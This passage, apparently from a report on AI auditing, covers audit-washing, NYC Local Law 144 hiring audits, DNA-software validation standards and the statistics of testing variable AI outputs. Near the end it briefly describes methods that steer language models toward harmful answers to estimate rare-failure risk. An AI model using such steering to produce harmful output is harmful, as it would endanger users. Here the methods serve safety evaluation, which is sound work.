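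Participants rated their interest in the ads from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average fell from 3.89 in the first week to 2.74 in the second, and their sense that the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Targeting therefore made a clear difference, although participants were roughly neutral even about correctly targeted ads. Interest fell more for women (1.34 points) than for men (0.93), so some groups might lose more than others if regulators banned targeting.

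The researchers also reported that people got used to their partner's ads. After a week, interest in those ads had risen by 16.9%, while interest in their own had fallen by 1.6%. They suggest that much of targeting's success may come from repeated exposure. The evidence for the rise in interest is weaker, because it appeared only in a follow-up analysis. In the main statistical model, moving from the first week to the second significantly affected whether people recognised ads, but not how interested they were. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the rise would last.

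Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used a browser extension to control whether people on Twitter/X saw posts in algorithmic or chronological order.

An auditor could adapt the design to the hiring tool by giving recruiters identical fictional applications with different scores attached. This would show how much the scores influence recruiters, and whether they influence decisions about women and men equally. Using real applicants would put their job prospects at risk. Lam, Pandit and colleagues make a similar point about courts, where researchers could not ethically have judges decide real cases with a series of different algorithms.

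Either experiment would produce a measurement, but auditors would have no threshold for judging it, because no standard sets how much an ad should interest its viewer or how far a recruiter should follow a score.

### Power's critique of auditing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power of the London School of Economics raised doubts about auditing in general. He described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability and questioned whether the audits delivered it.

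Part of the argument is that auditors cannot easily see directly whether a hospital gives good care or a university teaches well, so they tend to check the organisation's own system for monitoring quality. The organisation responds by producing the records and targets that auditors know how to check. Everyone may then feel reassured, although nobody has learned whether the patients are healthier. Power calls audits "rituals of verification" in his subtitle.

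Power also argued that auditing moves the problem of trust without solving it. People who distrust a company's managers must trust its auditor instead. When an audit fails, they begin to distrust auditors too, and the usual remedy is to have someone check the auditors. Staff who know their employer does not trust them may put their effort into looking good on paper.

This critique applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and to the many DSA audits that relied on procedures and documents. It applies less well when an auditor recalculates the 83% from raw logs, because the auditor then learns something about the tool. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that checking the auditors can also be worthwhile, even if the checking never ends.

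### Access, consequences and a voice

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Abeba Birhane and their colleagues judge an audit by whether it holds anyone to account. They argue that outsiders need access to AI systems, that audit findings must have consequences, and that the people a system affects must have a say.

Much of the early evidence of harm came from outsider audits, in which academics or journalists test a company's system without a contract with the company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, credits these audits with a pivotal role in advocacy about AI's harms. Some outsiders use fake accounts. In a 2015 study described by Lam, Pandit and colleagues, researchers using such accounts found that Google showed more ads for high-paying jobs to those registered as male.

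Findings like these can lead to change when somebody acts on them. Other researchers showed that Facebook's controls let advertisers discriminate in job and housing ads, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued. An audit of facial recognition software found gender and racial biases, and a follow-up study found that the companies named in the audit later built less biased products.

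Outsiders can also check the work of paid auditors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, describes independent tests as a way to verify the audit reports that the DSA requires. It acknowledges that these tests can be hard to reproduce and that their results may soon be out of date. Fake accounts work only on systems open to the public, so an outsider could not test the hiring tool properly without help from an employer or the vendor.

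Access alone may achieve little. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. They found that these differ widely in design, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms. Birhane and colleagues (2024) similarly found that AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and learn too little about the organisation around it.

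For decades, social scientists have run experiments to measure discrimination, for example by sending equally qualified Black and white applicants to the same employers. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), these audit studies grew out of campaigns for social justice, and researchers often ran them with the communities concerned. Scholars have argued that the studies later moved away from those aims. Vecchione and colleagues want people who audit algorithms to learn from that history.

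### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system, and it can happen even when everything the auditor says is true. The hiring vendor could commission an accurate audit of its 83% figure and then advertise the tool as "independently audited for bias" to employers who plan to use a much stricter threshold.

The tactic works because people value audits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares algorithm audits with the financial audits that changed how businesses operated in the twentieth century, and expresses hope for a similar effect on technology. A company can benefit from the reputation of financial audits without submitting to an equally demanding examination.

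Auditors may also have reasons to keep their work undemanding. AI Now points out that policymakers' interest in audits has created business opportunities. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* warns that ambitious research methods may not survive the standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines of traditional audit firms. The large firms' reluctance to judge algorithms in the DSA audits is consistent with this prediction about incentives.

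A narrow audit becomes audit-washing when the company's public claims go further than the auditor's conclusion, but not if everyone involved describes the audit accurately.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

Two studies from 2026 show researchers' progress in building broader audits. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure and tried it on two real systems. All six researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and a PwC-sponsored centre there provided part of their funding.

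They use "assurance" for work that examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, carried out at several points in the system's life to improve it. They associate "audit" with looking for faults after release. Accountants do not separate the terms this way, because they count an audit of accounts as a kind of assurance engagement.

From gaps in earlier methods, Kim and colleagues derived five requirements for AI assurance:

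1. It examines both the process of building a system and the outcomes.
2. It covers every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects.
3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. Its designers have evidence that it is usable and effective.

Their prototype has four parts. A chart sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system. A set of interview questions covers six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to grade both process and outcomes on each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally, a report template combines the grades into one of four results:

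- The assessor had too little access to evaluate the system.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- It meets best practice.

The first result resembles an accountant's disclaimer. The others depend on what Kim and colleagues consider good practice, based on earlier research and their own experience.

The first trial was at a private company with over 1,000 employees, where the researchers interviewed four people about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. A leader said the project came from the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". This was the solutionism trap, and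 an auditor who tested only the tool's accuracy would have missed it.

The second system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end users. One user wanted to know how the model ultimately affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and knowledge had been lost in the process. Kim and colleagues concluded that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, it should probably come early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

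They also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. Most found the procedure comprehensive and expected it to be usable. One thought it too general, and another less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

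The trials tested only part of the design. The first requirement is to examine outcomes as well as process, but the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They also interviewed no affected people, although the second requirement is to include them. A housing worker doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions at all. The first trial was also an easy test, because the researchers had used its interviews to help design the grading grid.

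Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. It shows that interviews can uncover problems outside the software, but not that the procedure improves systems, because nobody carried out the recommendations and measured the results. They propose longer studies comparing teams that use the procedure with teams working as usual.

They also worry about performative compliance, where an organisation undergoes an assessment for show, and suggest that publishing the reports regularly might discourage it. Two experts wanted assessors to form a lasting partnership with the organisation. That could help the organisation improve, but an assessor who advises on a system and later reassesses it is partly judging their own advice.

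### A review of audits that look beyond the model

The second study, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), reviews other researchers' publications on system integration audits, which examine whether the parts of a system work properly together and with their surroundings.

Such audits have been standard in aviation since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it caused, so neither the software nor the pilots alone explain the crashes.

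They found three places where AI auditors look for similar failures, and illustrated them with medical examples.

| What has to fit together | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|
| Parts of one AI system | Whether errors creep in when patient records pass into a diagnostic model |
| An AI system and its surroundings | How doctors use the model's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first |
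| Two or more AI systems | How one model's summaries of patient records affect another model's estimate of risk |

From 4,259 search results, Davis and colleagues selected 58 publications that discussed auditing and looked beyond the model. They then compared these with three conditions that aviation audits meet:

- **Evidence about the whole system.** All 58 met this condition, because the reviewers had selected them for it. But some still relied on narrow measures. One study claimed to audit systems for detecting skin cancer while measuring only the accuracy of the models.
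- **An independent external auditor.** Most did not have one. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than half used the word "auditor" at all.
- **An established standard.** Fewer than 5% referred to one. Between them, the publications described more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 different qualities, including trust, transparency and robustness.

Of the publications, 65.5% proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues conclude that audits of this kind "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". In other words, they measure things that may well matter, but they lack the independence and agreed expectations that would let others rely on the result.

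Access was a common obstacle to audits. The parts of an AI system often belong to different companies, yet only about a quarter of the publications discussed the involvement of outside suppliers. An employer that wanted an audit of its whole hiring process might need cooperation from the vendor and from the developer of the vendor's underlying model. Davis and colleagues point out that auditors of medical devices and company IT systems routinely get such access, despite similar concerns about trade secrets.

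The review covers publications, not audits that firms have sold. It concentrated on academic databases and excluded ISO and IEEE standards themselves, so it may miss work by companies and community groups. It does show that when its searches ended in November 2024, published research offered auditors many ideas for examining a whole system but no agreed way to do it.

### Can a broad audit end in a verdict?

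Someone who prefers the accountants' approach could accept that all these harms are real and still object that an audit has to reach a conclusion, and that the auditor needs a defined subject and suitable criteria to do so. If the subject were "the tool's effect on society", the auditor would never know when they had enough evidence, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

The review supports this objection, since nobody can compare audits that assess 33 qualities in 28 ways. Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who want stronger audits, found that standards for evaluating AI systems were minimal at best. Selbst and colleagues go further, arguing that people will always contest what fairness means and that fixing one definition means picking a side. An auditor who chose the definition on their own would be making a political decision without the authority to make it.

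The objection rules out a general verdict that a system is fair, but an auditor can still test a precise claim that covers people as well as software. For example, an employer could claim that from January to June it interviewed women who applied for warehouse jobs at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. An auditor with the employer's records could test this under ISAE 3000, and would have found the 73% ratio. The claim also follows Selbst and colleagues' advice, because it includes both the tool and the recruiters and has a clear boundary.

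The harder, practical problem is that a vendor with 200 customers has its product in 200 workplaces, and each employer would have to open its records. An auditor could sample employers, perhaps including those with the strictest thresholds, but could not promise the same result at the others. Vendors might reasonably prefer to make claims only about their software, which leaves employers responsible for the rest.

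Some questions, such as whether employers should score applicants at all, do not belong in an audit opinion. An auditor could check that an employer consulted applicants before buying the tool and published its response to their concerns. But the employer could hold the consultation for show, and the auditor would then confirm only that it took place, much as Power feared.

Outsider audits can be useful without a formal verdict. Researchers only had to show what Facebook's controls allowed, because the law already set the criterion and a government department could enforce it. Where no criterion exists, someone has to explore first, for example by watching how recruiters use a tool before deciding what to test.

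## Can a system satisfy the audit criteria and still fail its purpose?

Brown considers the lack of suitable criteria the largest gap in AI assurance, which suggests that audits would improve once recognised bodies published some. Two groups of auditors already work from published rules. American crime laboratories have a standard for testing software that matches DNA samples, and employers in New York City must commission bias audits of their hiring tools. Researchers have compared the reports from both groups with what each set of rules was meant to achieve.

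### What DNA-matching software does

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people, and it can be hard to tell whether a suspect is one of them. Laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly the sample points to the suspect. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

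likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means the result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. The odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, so the ratio alone does not make them 1,000 to 1. A false positive is a ratio above 1 for someone whose DNA is not in the sample, and a false negative is a ratio below 1 for someone whose DNA is.

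Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must test it. This internal validation is meant partly to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, such as mixtures of DNA from no more than four people. Two federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratories had established.

In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. Compliance can help prosecutors, since one federal court counted it in favour of admitting the software's results. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) asked whether a laboratory could comply without achieving the standard's purpose. They treat internal validation as a kind of audit, although a laboratory testing software it plans to use is less independent than an outside auditor.

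### Five compliant reports

Jin and colleagues found five public validation reports, totalling over 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five covered versions of STRmix, one of the two leading programs.

The researchers listed every requirement for laboratories that ASB 018 states with "shall", then looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most lenient reading. On that basis, all five reports complied.

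They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet. They labelled passages in the reports that fell short of those aims, grouped the labels into themes, and returned to the standard to find the wording that had allowed each shortfall. They found gaps at all five stages of an audit.

| Stage | Aim | What the laboratories did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
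| Scope | Test the software together with its user | Two entered the true number of contributors, not an analyst's estimate | Laboratories must "consider" the effect of wrong estimates |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | All said ratios for true contributors should be "high", without a clear limit | They must "address" accuracy and error rates |
| Testing | Test enough samples of varied types | All measured accuracy only on samples from one person | They must perform "sufficient" studies |
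| Judgement | Decide which samples the software should not analyse | None set such a boundary | The standard does not define "limitations" or require a list of them |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports often described samples only as "varying" | Helping outsiders is "incumbent upon" laboratories, not something they "shall" do |

The first gap matters because analysts often misjudge the number of contributors. In New York's later report, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives followed. If a laboratory enters the true number in its test, the test leaves out a source of error that still affects its casework.

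A laboratory can meet ASB 018 without learning how often an analyst's wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer, because the standard covers error rates and analysts' inputs in separate requirements. The laboratory can measure error rates using correct inputs, then change the inputs and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls.

In Maryland's tests, the highest false positive rate was 1.3%, or about one in 77 comparisons with a non-contributor, and the highest false negative rate was 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated an acceptable error rate, so readers could not tell what result it would have considered a failure. A defence lawyer might well have chosen a stricter limit.

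The word "sufficient" was equally open to interpretation. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for false positives and negatives, while New York's later validation tested 40. Even if a laboratory saw no errors in 17 independent samples, the true error rate could be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence, or about 7% with 40 samples. None of the reports explained why its sample was large enough.

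When errors appeared, the laboratories rarely called them failures. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced false negatives. New York's later report relied on trained analysts to notice and correct odd results, but the laboratory had not tested whether they could.

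Jin and colleagues found only five of the about 100 reports they estimate exist for STRmix in the United States. The five share much of their language, partly because the developer supplies a template. Three predate ASB 018, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. A stricter assessor might have rejected some of the five. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software.

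The study therefore shows what the standard's wording permits, not how often laboratories do poor work or whether that work harmed any particular defendant. The reports' dates show that three laboratories could comply before the standard was published, so others could probably comply without changing what they do.

### The audit New York City requires

Local Law 144 centres on a more precise test. Its rules, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer using a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

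The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

Suppose a tool recommends 20% of the women and 30% of the men who apply for warehouse jobs:

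impact ratio for women = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

The men's ratio is 1 because their rate is the highest. The women's is 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so the employer can publish the ratios, keep using the tool and comply fully with the audit requirement.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law's supporters expected publicity to help applicants make better-informed choices and to lead employers to adopt fairer tools to protect their reputations. However, other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may give evidence to someone who wants to sue. A cautious lawyer might advise the employer not to publish and to risk a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day.

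### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search by 155 students in late 2023, who looked for audits as job applicants might and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employer may differ.

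Nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city defines in three ways:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

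An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview may not need an audit, even if another employer using the same tool does. Employers decide for themselves whether they need one, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

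Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of whom performed or supported these audits. Some who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. Others said it was difficult to get data from vendors, which have no duties under the law. Most of the auditors liked the law's intentions but did not think it worked very well.

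The published results may also be unusually good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors had told researchers that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Results were less favourable in a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. (Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination.) The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%.

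### What an impact ratio can hide

Auditors did not all apply the formula in the same way. It divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so the result can never exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. At the employer where the hiring tool recommended 300 of 1,000 women and 360 of 1,000 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 83%. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 300 ÷ 1,100, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 76%. If the tool recommended all 100 of these women, the ratio would rise to 101%.

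Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules allow audits to use test data instead of data from real applicants when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treated anyone. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no gender data and assumed a 50/50 split. Another said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

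Even complete and accurate data can give a misleading ratio, because auditors may pool results from different jobs and employers. For example, if the tool that recommended 20% of women for warehouse jobs also screens applicants for office jobs, auditors may combine the two sets of results.

| | Women recommended | Men recommended | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.67 |
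| Office | 336 of 800 (42%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 376 of 1,000 (37.6%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.04 |

Women do much worse than men in both jobs but slightly better overall, because most of them applied for office jobs, where the tool recommends more people. In the pooled audit, women would be the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1, and men would have 0.96. An auditor who followed the formula exactly would get this reassuring result. The same problem may occur in practice. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

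The city's rules also do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An employer whose recruiters favour men could therefore publish an audit that leaves the recruiters out.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

A regulator could catch some of these problems by reading the audits carefully. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

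The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

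All 32 companies had already published an audit, so even the Comptroller's count does not show how many employers should have published one but did not.

The department mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a city council committee that it had received few. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Mayuga also said that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and received no new resources to build it when the law passed.

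The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources and saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

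*Don't Try This in New York City*, a client alert published by the law firm WilmerHale in November 2026, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The prediction concerns the department's enforcement in general, and how tougher enforcement would affect hiring audits is not yet known.

### Precise criteria or broad ones

If standard-setters write a precise criterion, different auditors can reach the same result, but a company may satisfy it without serving its purpose, as in the pooled audit. If they write a broad one, such as testing "sufficient" samples, it can cover situations nobody foresaw, but whoever applies it decides what counts as passing. Under ASB 018, that is usually the laboratory that wants to use the software.

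Adding a pass mark to New York's law would not remove the difficulty. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would stop an employer from openly using a tool with a ratio of 0.67, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to pool data, choose a favourable year or decide that the law did not cover them. The governance and risk criteria that Lam and colleagues added to the city's test might expose some of these choices, but the auditor would also need more judgement to apply them.

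Jin and colleagues recommend a partial solution for ASB 018. A standard can set strict steps for auditors without setting every number. It could require each laboratory to write down the kinds of sample it expects to analyse and the highest error rates it will accept, then test the software against them and stop using it where it fails. If Maryland's laboratory had set a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, it would have had to report 1.3% as a failure.

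A laboratory could choose a generous limit instead, perhaps 5%. But it would have to do so openly, and a defence lawyer could ask in court why one false match in 20 was acceptable. This remedy works only if someone has the knowledge, motive and opportunity to challenge the limit. Criminal defendants sometimes have such a person, but job applicants rarely do, so a hiring standard would probably need to set stricter limits itself or rely on a regulator willing to question the employer's.

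Clearer criteria would fix many of the gaps in ASB 018 but fewer of those in New York. A better formula would not help an applicant whose employer decided no audit was necessary, or make a regulator look for employers that published nothing.

### Remedies and how to test them

Jin and colleagues propose that standards bodies state what every stage of an audit should achieve, then specify who must do each task and the minimum they must do. They also want people other than the standard's users to help write it. For example, laboratories might ask for flexibility and defence lawyers for fuller records.

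Groves and colleagues recommend that hiring laws provide clearer definitions, standards and oversight for auditors, better access to data, and duties for vendors as well as employers. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they want a public body to collect the audits in one place. Gerchick and colleagues add that employers should use a standard format and keep old audits available, because some had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

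These proposals respond to documented problems, but nobody has yet shown that the proposals work. A standards body could easily start by applying its draft to old reports that experts consider inadequate. If they all pass, the draft needs tightening. It could also give the same report to several assessors and measure how often they agree on whether it complies.

A harder test would measure whether audits find faults. Researchers could prepare DNA mixtures whose contributors they know, including types the software handles badly, and randomly assign laboratories to the old wording or the new. If the new wording works, laboratories using it should more often identify the difficult types and restrict the software's use. Their analysts should then make fewer errors on new samples without refusing many that the software could have handled.

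In New York, inspectors would need to visit a random sample of employers, including those that had published nothing, to get the first reliable estimate of how many covered employers comply. To find out whether applicants benefit, researchers could compare interview and hiring rates for similar jobs before and after a change in the rules, both in the city and in places without such a law. A rise in published audits would be weaker evidence of benefit, since employers could publish more audits without treating anyone differently.

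## What can tests establish about a system whose outputs vary?

ASB 018 tells laboratories to test "sufficient" samples without saying how many. A tester can calculate a number statistically, but only after deciding what the samples represent and how large an error matters. AI systems make both decisions harder, because people will use them in ways nobody has recorded, and the same input may not give the same output twice.

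### Sampling a ledger and sampling future uses

Accountants developed their idea of sufficient appropriate evidence for records that have stopped changing. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), says every item in the population should have a chance of selection. In one of its examples, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects $60,000 for the whole population. An auditor who could not accept the remaining uncertainty could examine the other 950 items.

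The hiring tool's logs for last year are a ledger of this kind. If the logs are complete and the auditor uses all of them, the 83% has no sampling error. But nobody can list next year's applications, so the auditor has to choose test applications to stand in for them.

When a system's outputs vary, a tester samples both from the possible inputs and from the possible outputs for each input. A language model, for example, calculates probabilities for the next word, or part of a word, and uses them to pick one at random. Its temperature setting controls how readily it picks less likely words. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompt to a model many times and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A test result therefore holds only for the settings used.

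### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, and an auditor wants to know how often it gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

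When a system passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. Accountants already use this arithmetic. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an American accountants' guide, gives an upper limit of 1.0% when an auditor finds no deviations in 300 items.

At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean tests.

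The calculation depends above all on the tests resembling real use. If the auditor writes clear, complete questions and the public sends half-sentences in several languages, the 0.1% bound applies only to the clear questions. The system must also stay the same during and after the tests, and the auditor must recognise every failure. If the software that marks the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

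Test results can easily lose independence when testers repeat the same prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates from 9,000 answers per model to only 90 prompts. Repetition shows how a model's answers to those prompts vary, but it reveals little about its answers to other prompts. Suppose a model always failed on 1% of the prompts people send. A random set of 90 prompts would have about a 40% chance of including none of these (0.99⁹⁰), however many times the tester repeated the set.

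Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when none had appeared. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew, so the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

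Nazeri and colleagues' program steers a model towards harmful answers to a given prompt and adds up the probabilities of the ones it finds. If the program has classified the answers correctly, the total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the model will answer that prompt harmfully. This method can reveal a risk that ordinary sampling misses, but a low minimum does not show that the model is safe.

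### How many cases it takes to find a gap

To check the hiring tool for bias, an auditor has to compare two rates. Suppose the tool's underlying rates are 30% for men and 27% for women. The usual formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 − 0.27)² ≈ 3,550

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting this gap if it exists. Roughly 3,500 women and 3,500 men would therefore be enough, assuming that the applicants are independent of each other and resemble future applicants, and that the tool does not change. Larger gaps can be detected with far fewer applicants. For rates of 30% and 36%, about 960 in each group would be enough.

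Even with 3,500 in each group, one audit in five would miss the three-point gap. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, especially in a small sample. Missing a real gap is also the kind of mistake auditors worry about most. Under AS 2315, wrongly accepting a figure threatens the audit's effectiveness, whereas wrongly rejecting one mainly causes extra work.

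The same arithmetic applies to the vendor's 83%. At the employer where the tool recommended 300 of 1,000 women and 360 of 1,000 men, the ratio is an exact description of last year's recommendations. But as an estimate of how the tool treats similar applicants in general, it has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 94%. An auditor would need about 9,500 applicants of each sex, with the same observed rates, for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

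### Littlewood and Strigini on very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. Passenger aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought such a strict limit could be reasonable, since a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing alone.

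They assumed that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the tester starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability that the software will run for another *t* hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

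After fixing a fault, the tester needs another long run without failures to trust the software, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Engineers also tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

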